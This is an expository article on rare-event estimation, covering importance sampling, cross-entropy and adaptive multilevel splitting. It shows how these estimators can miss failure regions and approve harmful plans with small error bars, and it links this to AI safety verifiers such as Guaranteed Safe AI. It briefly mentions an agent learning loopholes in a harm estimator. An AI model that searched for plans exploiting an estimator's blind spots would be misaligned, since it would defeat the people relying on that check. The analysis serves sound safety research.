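# Plans whose harm falls in regions that a rare-event estimator neglects

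## Estimating a very small probability of harm

Rare-event estimation uses simulation to estimate the probability of something that almost never happens. Engineers use it when a failure would be catastrophic and no formula gives its probability. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) lists the collision of two aircraft, the penetration of a nuclear shield and the ruin of an insurance company among the events studied this way. Many of these probabilities are between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, or lower. Ordinary random sampling takes far too long at such odds, so the standard methods steer the simulation towards the failures its designers expect, then correct the estimate for the steering.

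These estimates can mislead someone who uses them to choose among plans. A search for a plan with low estimated harm can select one that causes harm in a way the steered simulation hardly ever reaches. The estimate for that plan is then close to zero, with a small error bar, even if nobody intended to deceive.

### Plans and the acceptance rule

A plan, written π, is any policy, design or course of action that somebody is considering, such as a car's control software or a sequence of steps that an AI system proposes. Its outcome depends on circumstances that the planner does not control, such as the weather, other people's behaviour or the failure of a part, and x stands for one complete set of these circumstances. A world model supplies the probability distribution over x, which is called the nominal distribution, p.

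Some circumstances lead to harm under the plan and the rest do not. The harmful ones make up the plan's failure region, or several separate failure regions if the plan can go wrong in unrelated ways. The probability of harm is then

μ(π) = the probability that x, drawn from p, lies in a failure region of π.

An acceptance rule sets a limit δ and approves a plan π only if its estimated harm, μ̂(π), is below δ. The rule uses an estimate because nobody can observe the true value, μ(π), directly.

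*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general version of this rule. Developers would equip an AI system with a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. In the paper's formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. The acceptance rule above is the special case in which the number is the probability of harm and the permissible set is everything below δ.

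The verifier can use methods other than sampling. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is at level 6. Level 7 adds a search that begins where the designers most expect trouble, and level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true probability. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, so a steered simulation that stops after a practical number of runs would not be enough. But their definition allows estimates that converge only with more computation, and developers would probably settle for these wherever they cannot produce proofs.

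Dalrymple's own programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, is part of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and runs from 2024 until the end of 2027. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme dropped a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were gaining the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, Ammann moves £18 million into verification tools and concedes that early international agreement on a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI has become less likely. The specifications that the programme aims to express still include limits on the probability of harm, now measured against the outcome of doing nothing. It mainly seeks mathematical certificates as evidence for these limits.

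Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested a rule of this kind on a toy problem. Their guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. The agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, and a reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the episode. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to an action, an hour or a whole plan. Bengio and colleagues are mostly concerned with uncertainty about which theory of the world is true, rather than sampling error, but their list of open problems includes the possibility that the agent proposing the actions has learned to find loopholes in the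 risk estimator.

Regulators of automated vehicles come fairly close to a numerical rule. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market entry, though manufacturers may base their case on other measures. It allows simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road, but not as a substitute for the required physical tests. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also combine simulation with track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules appear to contain no explicit δ. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes an approach based on audited safety management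 instead of stated performance metrics.

### The cost of plain simulation

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw n sets of circumstances independently from p, simulate the plan in each, and report the fraction of runs that end in harm. Each run ends in harm with probability μ, so its outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, has variance μ(1 − μ). The fraction therefore has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

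For tiny probabilities the absolute size of this error is not informative. An error of 0.001 is excellent for a fair coin and useless for an event with probability 0.00001. The useful quantity is the relative error, the standard error divided by the probability itself:

relative error = √((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

The expected number of harmful runs is nμ. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful runs, which takes about 10 million runs in total if μ is 10⁻⁵. For the estimate to fall within 10% of the true value in 95% of studies, each study needs about 38 million runs. At the European Union's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 10% relative standard error would require about a billion simulated hours of driving.

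In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) instead use "relative error" for the variance of a single run divided by μ², which is about 100,000 for plain simulation at μ = 10⁻⁵. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the relative error defined above. They also proved that if μ shrinks exponentially as the event becomes more extreme, and the number of runs grows only polynomially, the probability that plain simulation's relative error exceeds any fixed tolerance below 100% tends to one.

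The problem is worse when no run ends in harm. The estimate and the standard error computed from the sample are then both zero, so the usual confidence interval collapses to the single point 0, as Rubino and Tuffin point out. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing intervention, which may suggest that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a clean million miles 37% of the time. They add that even this inference fails if human drivers later change how they behave around such cars. In that case p itself is wrong, and better sampling from p does not help.

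### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the circumstances from a different distribution, the proposal q, under which harm turns up more often. It then multiplies each harmful draw by a correction. Write 1(harm) for a function that equals 1 when x lies in a failure region and 0 otherwise. By definition

μ = ∫ 1(harm) p(x) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = ∫ 1(harm) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

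The right-hand side is the average of 1(harm) · p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. So one draws x₁, …, xₙ from q, simulates the plan in each, and computes

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ 1(harm in xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. If q produces some set of circumstances a thousand times as often as p does, each such draw has a weight of 1/1000. The estimator μ̂ is unbiased, meaning that its average value is exactly μ, provided that q gives some probability, however small, to every part of the failure region that has probability under p. Where q gives none, the division by q(x) is impossible.

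Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that harm occurs when a sensor's error, which follows a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4.265 standard deviations, an event with probability 10⁻⁵. If the proposal is a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4.265, half of all draws end in harm. The weight is about 0.00011 at the threshold and falls quickly beyond it, averaging 0.00002 over the harmful draws. Half of 0.00002 is 10⁻⁵, which matches the true probability. The variance of one run divided by μ² drops from about 100,000 to 4.8, so a relative error of 10% takes about 480 runs instead of 10 million.

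### Splitting

The other main method, multilevel splitting, leaves p alone and approaches the failure in stages. The designers choose a score function, a number meant to show how close a simulated run is to failure, and a series of rising thresholds A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ, the last of which is the failure itself. A run must pass each threshold to reach the next, so

μ = P(A₁) · P(A₂ given A₁) · … · P(Aₖ given Aₖ₋₁).

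The method estimates each factor of the probability separately, starting each stage from copies of the runs that got furthest in the previous stage. Five factors of one tenth multiply to 10⁻⁵, and each is easy to estimate. If the five estimates were independent, 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in all, would bring the relative error of the product to about 10%.

### What unbiasedness promises

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions of a study, but a person who has to approve or reject a plan usually has only one study, and its estimate can be far from the true value. Suppose the true probability of harm μ is 10⁻⁵ and each study uses plain simulation, which is unbiased, with 10,000 runs. About 90% of studies contain no harmful run and return zero. About 9% contain one and return 10⁻⁴, and a few return more. The average over all studies is exactly 10⁻⁵, but each study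 returns either zero or a figure at least ten times too high. If the limit on the probability of harm is δ = 10⁻⁶, the plan exceeds it by a factor of ten but still passes in about 90% of studies.

A small relative error protects the user of a single study, and for importance sampling that error depends entirely on the proposal q. Rubino and Tuffin consider a component whose lifetime is exponential with rate 1, where the event of interest is survival beyond some time T. If the proposal is exponential with a rate above 2, the estimator is still unbiased but its variance is infinite. Such a proposal samples long lifetimes less often than they really occur, and the weights on those it does sample grow without limit as the lifetime increases. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

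### The guess about how failure happens

The perfect proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to the failure region, q(x) = 1(harm) · p(x)/μ. Every draw from it ends in harm and every weight equals μ, so a single run gives the exact answer. But writing it down requires already knowing μ and the whole failure region, so practical proposals approximate it from partial knowledge.

Huang, Lam and Zhao observe in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information* (2018) that this knowledge often comes from analysing the system. In the textbook case, with normally distributed circumstances and a single convex failure region, the designer centres the proposal on the dominating point, the most likely point of the region. An error in locating this point can make the estimate less precise. Huang and colleagues showed that if the centre is off by a distance d, their upper bound on the estimator's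 second moment (its variance plus μ²) grows by a factor of e^(d²), which is 2.7 for an error of one standard deviation and about 8,000 for an error of three.

For a black box such as the software of a self-driving car, no such analysis may be available. In that case, Huang and colleagues use half of the runs for a broad exploratory sample and centre the proposal on the most probable failure in that sample. The proposal then depends on what the exploration happened to find instead of on the designer's knowledge. Arief and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods applied to black boxes can seriously underestimate the probability without any sign of it in the standard diagnostics. Failure regions also differ from plan to plan, so a proposal designed for one plan may suit the next one badly.

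Splitting requires a similar judgement, because the score function depends on an assumption about what a run looks like on its way to failure. Plain simulation needs no such assumption, but it reaches each failure region only with its probability under p, so it needs millions of runs. Importance sampling and splitting avoid most of those runs, but they have to start from a guess about how the plan will fail.

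## How an importance-sampling proposal misses a failure region

Designers usually centre an importance-sampling proposal on their guess at a single point, the most likely set of circumstances in which the plan causes harm. There are good mathematical reasons for this. But the plan may also fail in circumstances far from that point, and the proposal may produce none of those failures in any practical number of runs.

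### Dominating points

Large deviations theory is the branch of probability that studies how quickly the probabilities of extreme events shrink. Suppose that the circumstances x follow a standard normal distribution in one or more dimensions. The density falls steeply with distance from the origin, so the probability of a failure region depends mainly on its nearest point, a:

μ ≈ e^(−|a|²/2).

Here |a| is the distance from the origin to a, and the approximation omits factors that change much more slowly than the exponential. For other distributions, a rate function I(x) replaces |x|²/2, and a is the point in the region where I is smallest.

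When harm occurs, x is therefore probably close to a, which makes a the natural centre for a proposal. The usual way to move p there is exponential tilting. It multiplies the density by e^(s·x) and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean from the origin to s and leaves its shape unchanged, so the tilt s = a centres the proposal on a. The importance weight is then

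w(x) = e^(−|a|²/2) · e^(−a·(x−a)).

The first factor is the same for every draw and is close to μ. The second depends on where x lies relative to the plane through a perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. It is at most 1 beyond this plane and grows exponentially with distance from the plane on the origin's side. If the whole failure region lies beyond the plane, as any convex region does, no harmful draw has a large weight and the proposal works well.

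A failure region may instead bend back across the plane, or have a separate part on the other side of the origin. It then has several dominating points. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines these for normal distributions as a minimal set of points such that every failure lies beyond the plane through at least one of them. Each is typically the most likely failure in its own part of the region. A mixture with a component at every dominating point keeps the necessary number of runs small, but leaving out a component can remove that guarantee.

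The reason is clear from the second moment of a single run, which determines the variance:

∫ 1(harm) · w(x)² · q(x) dx = ∫ 1(harm) · w(x) · p(x) dx.

The right-hand side is μ times the average weight over failures drawn from p. A region that q almost never samples therefore still counts with its full probability under p, and its weights are very large because q is in the denominator.

### How a region gets left out

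The simplest cause is an incomplete list of scenarios. Engineers often generate test cases from their knowledge of the domain, and a proposal built around those cases can miss the failures they leave out. Some safety programmes use a fixed set of tests drawn from crash databases. Arief and colleagues cite the car-assessment programme Euro NCAP as an example and point out that such databases cover only human drivers. If driving software fails in a way that people do not, the database probably has no record of it.

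A designer who knows about every failure region may still be unable to cover them all with one exponential tilt. In *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, Dieker and Mandjes (2003) proved that, under standard convexity conditions, at most one tilt can be asymptotically efficient, and that none is if two different points tie as the most likely failure. A tilt is asymptotically efficient if the number of runs needed for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than exponentially as the event becomes rarer.

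For normally distributed circumstances, their condition is that the tilt to a is efficient if the failure region stays outside a ball of radius 2|a| centred on −a. This is less strict than convexity, so the region may curve back a little without making the tilt inefficient. In one dimension, with the nearest failure at γ, the ball is the interval from −3γ to γ. Failures at −2γ are therefore enough to make the tilt to γ inefficient, although they are far less likely than failures at γ.

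When designers do not know where the failures are, they often use the cross-entropy method, which adapts the proposal automatically. It starts with an easier threshold, so that many draws exceed it. It fits a distribution from a chosen family to those draws, samples from the fitted distribution, raises the threshold and repeats until it reaches the real failure threshold. The fit aims to minimize the relative entropy of the perfect proposal with respect to q. This is the average, over draws from the perfect proposal, of the logarithm of the perfect proposal's density divided by q's density.

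The method estimates this criterion from the draws it has made, so a region without draws contributes nothing to the estimate. The exact criterion would penalize the omission heavily, because the ratio is huge wherever the perfect proposal has probability and q has almost none. The family of proposals may also be too simple. For example, a single normal distribution of fixed width cannot cover two distant regions. Arief and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cross-entropy proposal that finds too few dominating points, which can happen because the family is restrictive or because the fitted parameters converge poorly.

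A more flexible proposal family helps only if the fitted proposal uses that flexibility. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) tested learned proposals on a simulated F-16 in a dive. A collision-avoidance system levels the wings and pulls the nose up while the roll and pitch sensors drift. The aircraft fails if it hits the ground or stalls. The space of circumstances has 202 dimensions, and plain simulation gave a reference failure probability of 6.11 × 10⁻⁴.

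Kruse and colleagues fitted mixtures of eight normal distributions, more than enough components for the two kinds of failure, stalls and ground collisions. The ordinary mixtures produced only stalls, and their estimates were roughly 10⁻⁶, about 0.1% to 0.2% of the reference value. A restricted type of mixture, which describes each component with only a few directions of variation, produced both kinds of failure, but its average estimates were still only about a half and a third of the reference value, depending on the fitting method.

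The collapse probably does not explain the whole shortfall, because ordinary mixtures fitted with the cross-entropy method also underestimated the failure probability by more than 99% in the other four test configurations. Fitting full covariance matrices in so many dimensions is numerically unstable, which may account for much of the error. In the F-16 test, the coverage score did not reveal the collapse. Kruse and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real failures that have a generated sample nearby, and the collapsed mixtures scored higher than the mixtures that had found both failures. They had calculated coverage on the sensor disturbances, and they saw that ground collisions were missing only when they plotted the resulting flights.

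When each simulation takes a lot of computation, engineers often train a faster statistical model of the system, called a surrogate, and use its predictions to choose the proposal. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, note that nothing in an earlier method of this type forces it to explore the whole space, so it can miss an isolated failure region if its starting samples are not diverse enough. They also note that classical reliability methods, which approximate the boundary of the failure region with a simple local formula, are fast but lose accuracy when the region is strongly curved or has several parts.

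### An underestimate with a small error bar

Arief and colleagues analysed the simplest case of a missing dominating point. The circumstances are a single number x with the standard normal distribution, p = N(0,1). The plan causes harm if x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, where γ is large and k is between 0 and 3. The designer knows only about the upper region and uses the proposal q = N(γ,1), for which the weight is

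w(x) = e^(−γx + γ²/2).

Let Φ̄(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The true probability of harm is μ = Φ̄(γ) + Φ̄(kγ), and the second moment of one run is

e^(γ²) · [Φ̄(2γ) + Φ̄((k−1)γ)].

The Φ̄(2γ) term comes from the upper region and causes no trouble, because when multiplied by e^(γ²) and divided by Φ̄(γ)² it grows only in proportion to γ. The other term, Φ̄((k−1)γ), comes from the lower region. If k is at most 1, this term is at least one half, so the second moment is at least e^(γ²)/2 while μ² shrinks towards zero. If k is between 1 and 3, the ratio of the second moment to μ² grows roughly like e^((2−(k−1)²/2)γ²). That exponent is positive when k is below 3, which agrees with the interval from −3γ to γ in Dieker and Mandjes' condition.

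A user who runs the simulation will see no sign of this. Arief and colleagues proved that, if the number of runs n grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate concentrates on Φ̄(γ), the probability of the upper region alone. The chance that it differs from Φ̄(γ) by more than a fraction ε is of order γ/(nε²). With similarly high probability, the relative error computed from the sample, which they define as a ratio of variance to squared mean, is at most of order γ. The estimate therefore appears to have converged on the failure probability, although it includes only the upper region's share.

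A draw from q lands in the lower region with probability Φ̄((k+1)γ), because it must fall at least (k+1)γ below q's centre. This probability shrinks exponentially in γ², so a polynomial number of runs almost certainly contains no such draw. If there is none, the estimate is the same as those runs would have given for a plan that fails only above γ. For that plan, q is a good proposal, and the usual bounds on an average apply.

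The earlier sensor example, with its threshold and proposal both at 4.265, shows the size of the effect if we assume that large negative errors also cause harm. The table compares two positions for the lower threshold.

| | Lower threshold −3.41 (k = 0.8) | Lower threshold −5.12 (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Typical estimate | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
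| Relative standard error computed from 10,000 runs | 2% | 2% |
| True variance of one run, divided by μ² | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Average number of runs per draw below the lower threshold | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

At k = 0.8 the typical estimate is 33 times too low. If the acceptance rule sets the limit δ at 10⁻⁴, it accepts a plan that exceeds the limit by a factor of more than three, based on an estimate with an apparent error of 2%. Plain simulation would have done much better, with a relative error of 10% after about 300,000 runs, because the lower region is not especially rare under p.

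At k = 1.2 the true variance is even larger relative to μ², yet the typical estimate is only 1.5% too low because the missing region is so improbable. A large true variance can therefore occur with either a good or a bad estimate. The dangerous case here is k below 1, where the designer has found a less likely failure and overlooked a more likely one.

### Why the apparent variance misleads

The same sample supplies both the estimate and its error bar, so if it has no draws from the lower region, that region's contribution is missing from both the average and the estimated variance. In the example with k = 0.8, a draw just below the lower threshold has a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁰, while every harmful draw above the upper threshold has a weight of 0.0001 or less. Practically all of the true variance comes from the lower region.

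In almost every study, the record of draws, outcomes and weights is identical to the record for a plan with no lower failure region, so no statistic calculated from it can distinguish the two plans. Telling them apart requires other information, such as draws from a different distribution or an analysis of the system.

The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of extremely rare studies. With 10,000 runs and k = 0.8, roughly one study in 12 billion contains a draw from the lower region. The estimated probability in such a study is at least 1.8 million, and about 4 million on average. These absurd values offset the underestimates in all the other studies, so the long-run average is exactly 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

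A poor proposal sometimes produces a wide error bar, which gives the user some warning. Suppose that harm occurs only above 4.265, but the designer aims too far and centres the proposal on 8. The most likely failures are then in the proposal's lower tail. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is typically around 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value. However, one draw usually supplies most of that estimate, so the computed error bar is wide. This happens because the failure region is continuous, and a few draws reach the edge of the part that the proposal neglects. A separate failure region can be so far away that no draw comes near it, and the error bar then gives no warning of it.

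### Proposals that do worse than plain simulation

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases in which an estimator performs provably badly even when the designer uses the proposal that large deviations theory recommends. In some cases, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator as the event becomes rarer. In others, it increases or is infinite. The event can occur in more than one way in all of their examples. For each example, they also found an efficient estimator that gives explicit weight to the less likely paths that the leading-order theory ignores.

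Dieker and Mandjes give a two-dimensional example of the same kind. Each run averages n independent pairs of standard normal numbers. The event occurs if the average of the first coordinate is at least 3/2 or the average of the second is at least 1. The event is most likely to occur near (0, 1), so the recommended tilt under the theory is to that point. To reach a fixed relative error, this tilt needs a number of runs that grows like e^(7n/8), which is worse than the e^(n/2) or so needed by plain simulation. The best single tilt needs about e^(n/12) runs. It is to (1/6, 2/3), a compromise between the two thresholds at which the event does not occur.

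The variance becomes infinite if the neglected side has a long enough tail. Suppose that the density of x is proportional to e^(−3x) above zero and to e^(−|x|) below zero, and that both very high and very low values cause harm. A tilt by s, with s between −1 and 3, changes the two tails to e^(−(3−s)x) and e^(−(1+s)|x|). The mean of the tilted distribution is

1/(3−s) − 1/(1+s),

which is positive only if s is greater than 1. On the negative side the weight grows like e^(s|x|), so the second moment contains an integral of e^((s−1)|x|) over all the harmful values below zero. For s of 1 or more, this integral is infinite. Every tilt that centres the proposal on a positive value therefore has infinite variance, however far below zero the lower threshold lies.

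These results are alarming if variance is the measure of quality, but they don't show what a user with a limited number of runs will get. The comparison between k = 0.8 and k = 1.2 suggests that the variance alone is not enough to predict this.

### What too small a sample estimates

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, studied the estimate itself when the number of runs is too small. In their setting, each run has n independent steps, and the event occurs if the average of the steps lies in a set A that does not contain the ordinary mean. The probability of the event shrinks exponentially as n grows, so n measures rarity here. They let the number of runs, m, grow exponentially too, as m = e^(rn), so a larger r means more runs for the same n.

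Under the proposal, the average of a run falls near a point x with probability roughly e^(−n·J(x)), where J is the proposal's rate function. Among e^(rn) runs, the expected number near x is about e^(n(r−J(x))). As n grows, this number goes to infinity if J(x) is below r and to zero if J(x) is above r. The sample therefore covers the part of A where J is below r, which Choi and Glynn call A_r, and almost certainly contains nothing from the rest of A.

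Their theorem for exponential tilts gives the consequence for the estimate. As n grows,

(1/n) · log μ̂ → −(the smallest value of I on A_r),

where I is the rate function under the nominal distribution. The logarithm of the probability of A_r has the same limit. So, on an exponential scale, the estimator converges to the probability of the smaller event A_r instead of A. The limit can only rise or stay the same as r increases, since a larger budget covers more of A. Too small a sample therefore leads to an underestimate, or to zero if A_r is empty.

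In the two-sided example, A_r contains the upper region for any positive r, but it contains the lower region only when r exceeds the value of J at the lower threshold. Until then, extra runs make the estimate of the upper region more precise but do not bring the total closer to the true value. At k = 1.2, the error falls to about 1.5% after about 20,000 runs and stays there until about 3 × 10²⁰ runs. Plain simulation would become more accurate after roughly 430 million runs, because it reaches the lower region much sooner. Choi and Glynn describe the same plateau and crossover for a similar case, using a measure of accuracy they propose as an alternative to the variance.

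They also checked the predicted sample sizes numerically, using standard normal steps and an event that occurs when the average exceeds 0.8. For each of several tilts, the estimates settled at about the number of runs the theorem predicts. Before that point, proposals that aimed too low produced no events, while those that aimed too high produced events but gave estimates that were too low.

The necessary number of runs grows roughly as

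e^(n·D),

where D is the relative entropy, per step, of the distribution conditioned on failure with respect to the proposal. A proposal that closely resembles the conditional distribution has a small D and needs few runs. If the proposal gives very little probability to the places where most failures occur, D is large. This is the same quantity that the cross-entropy method tries to minimize, and Choi and Glynn note the connection.

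Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis arrived at the same sample size in separate work on importance sampling in general. According to Choi and Glynn, that work establishes how many runs are necessary for a reliable estimate but does not describe the estimate when there are fewer. The small-sample theorem covers that case and explains why the estimate tends to be too low rather than merely noisy.

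The rule is fairly accurate in the sensor example, even though x is a single number there and the theorem concerns the limit of large n. For k = 0.8, the total relative entropy of the conditional distribution with respect to the proposal is about 31.7, which corresponds to 6 × 10¹³ runs. The exact calculation gave one draw from the lower region in every 1.2 × 10¹⁴ runs. For k = 1.2, most failures are in the upper region, and a modest number of runs gives a roughly correct estimate despite the enormous variance.

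Choi and Glynn's analysis also explains why the apparent variance is a poor guide to when to stop sampling. Users commonly continue until the relative error computed from the sample falls below a chosen level. This rule can stop them too early because the regions that contribute most to the mean are not necessarily those that contribute most to the second moment. When a sample covers the former but not the latter, the computed error is temporarily small. Choi and Glynn cite earlier work in which the relative variance computed from a fixed number of runs fell as the event became rarer, even though the estimation problem became harder.

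The sample-size rule is not an easy alternative, because calculating D requires knowing the distribution of circumstances given failure, including the failures that the proposal misses. Estimating D from the existing runs leaves those failures out. In the example with k = 0.8, the estimate would use only the upper region and put the total relative entropy at about 1.5, which suggests that around five runs are enough.

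## How a splitting score misses a path to failure

Multilevel splitting simulates all of its runs under the nominal distribution p, so it has no proposal distribution to misplace. It uses a score function to decide which runs to continue and which to abandon. If the score measures progress along one path to failure, runs on another path can get low scores and be abandoned early. The estimate then leaves out most of the harm on that path, often without a wide error bar.

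### Adaptive multilevel splitting

The basic method needs thresholds that the designers fix in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting takes them from the runs themselves. Lopes and Lelièvre (2017), in *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method*, describe it for simulations that start near a safe state and end either in failure or with a return to safety. One study goes as follows:

1. Simulate N independent runs, each until it fails or returns to the safe state.
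2. Rank the runs by the highest score that each one reached.
3. Discard the k lowest runs. The highest score among them becomes the new threshold.
4. Replace each discarded run. Pick a survivor at random, copy it up to the moment when it first exceeded the threshold, and simulate the rest with fresh random numbers.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every run has reached the top score.

The estimate is the product of the survival fractions,

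μ̂ = (r/N) · (1 − k₁/N) · (1 − k₂/N) · … · (1 − k_J/N),

where round j discards kⱼ runs, J is the number of rounds, and r is the number of final runs that end in failure. As in basic splitting, each factor estimates one conditional probability. With N = 100 and one discard per round, each factor is 0.99, and an estimate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 1,150 rounds. Discarding the same number each time makes these conditional probabilities equal, which reduces the variance, as *Approximating committor functions* (2026) notes.

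When several runs tie at the threshold, the algorithm must discard all of them. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, tested a faulty version that discarded only one run per round even when there were ties. On a problem with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, its average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹². If every run has the same highest score, discarding the ties leaves no runs to copy. This is called extinction, and the resulting estimate is zero.

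Bréhier and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased if ties are handled correctly, for any number of runs, any number of discards and practically any score. The only condition is that every run that fails must exceed the score's top level, which designers can always ensure by giving failure an infinite score.

### The ideal score

The choice of score still has a large effect on the variance. The best score is the committor, the probability that a run starting from the present state will fail before it returns to safety. Two runs with the same committor value are equally likely to fail before returning to safety, whichever path they are on. Only the ranking matters, so any increasing function of the committor works equally well.

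Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, quote the theoretical limits for a large ensemble of N runs when each round discards one run. The variance of the estimate, multiplied by N, lies between μ² · ln(1/μ), which the committor achieves, and 2μ(1 − μ), twice the value for plain simulation. For a probability μ = 10⁻⁵, a relative error of 10% therefore requires an ensemble of about 1,150 runs with the committor, or about 14,000 complete or partial runs including replacements. With the worst possible score, it requires an ensemble of 20 million.

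Nobody knows the committor in a realistic problem, because its value at the starting state is the probability the study is meant to estimate. Rolland and Simonnet (2014) point out in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* that one can compute the committor directly for systems with two or three variables, where splitting is much less useful. In practice, designers build a score from quantities they can observe and believe to be relevant.

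### A path that looks safe at first

Suppose a car's software can cause a crash in two ways. In the first, the car gradually gets closer to the vehicle ahead, and the designers use this closeness as the score. In the second, the brakes overheat on a long descent with an empty road ahead, so the score stays low until the car fails to stop.

Suppose the first path has a probability of 10⁻⁷. Suppose 1% of runs take the second path from the start and one in a thousand of those crashes, so a crash by this path has a probability of 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that until the crash, every run on the second path scores lower than every run on the first.

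A study with 100 runs begins with about one run on the second path. The first rounds discard it and replace it with a copy of a run that got close to another vehicle. From then on, no run can reach the second path, so the study can include a brake failure only if one occurred among the original 100 runs, which happens in about one study in a thousand. The other 999 give estimates of around 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too low.

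In the exceptional study, one of the 100 runs has the top score from the start. The algorithm never discards it, and its copies gradually replace the others. The estimate in such a study averages about 0.01. Since 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, the method is unbiased, though any one study is unlikely to come close to the right answer.

For the second path, splitting does no better here than 100 runs of plain simulation. That is still better than importance sampling in the two-sided sensor example, where the proposal reached the lower region about once in 10¹⁴ draws. A splitting study draws its N original runs from p, so it reaches every path at least as often as N plain runs would. But N is often small. Esclapez and colleagues used 25 runs per study, and Bréhier and colleagues mostly used 100.

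### The two-channel experiment

Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect on a standard test problem from chemical physics. A particle moves in a plane, pulled downhill on an energy landscape and pushed by random kicks. The landscape has two deep wells, near (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The particle starts close to the left well, and the rare event is reaching the right well before falling back into the left one.

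Two channels connect the wells. The lower one crosses a single high pass, while the upper one goes through a shallow third well near (0, 1.5). The parameter β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β makes the random kicks weaker and the event rarer.

Each study used 100 runs, discarded one run per round, and was repeated up to 6 million times. The three scores were the distance from the left well, the closeness to the right well, and the horizontal position. All three are reasonable guesses because each must increase when a particle crosses from left to right. The table gives results at β = 10 for two scores. The omitted score behaved much like the horizontal position.

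| | Distance from the left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Share of these that used only the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
| Their average estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share that used only the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Their average estimate | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all studies | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

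The averages roughly agree, as they should for an unbiased method, but with the horizontal score the average comes mostly from a handful of studies. Studies that used only the upper channel contribute 0.92 × 0.0004 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is three quarters of the average. A typical study used only the lower channel and returned about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, too low by a factor of almost four.

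The upper channel carries about three quarters of the probability. Bréhier and colleagues estimated each channel separately, and the distance score gave 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the upper channel and 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the lower. The horizontal score gave similar figures, but after 6 million studies its confidence interval for the upper channel was still wider than the estimate. It would need roughly 1,500 times as many studies to match the distance score's precision.

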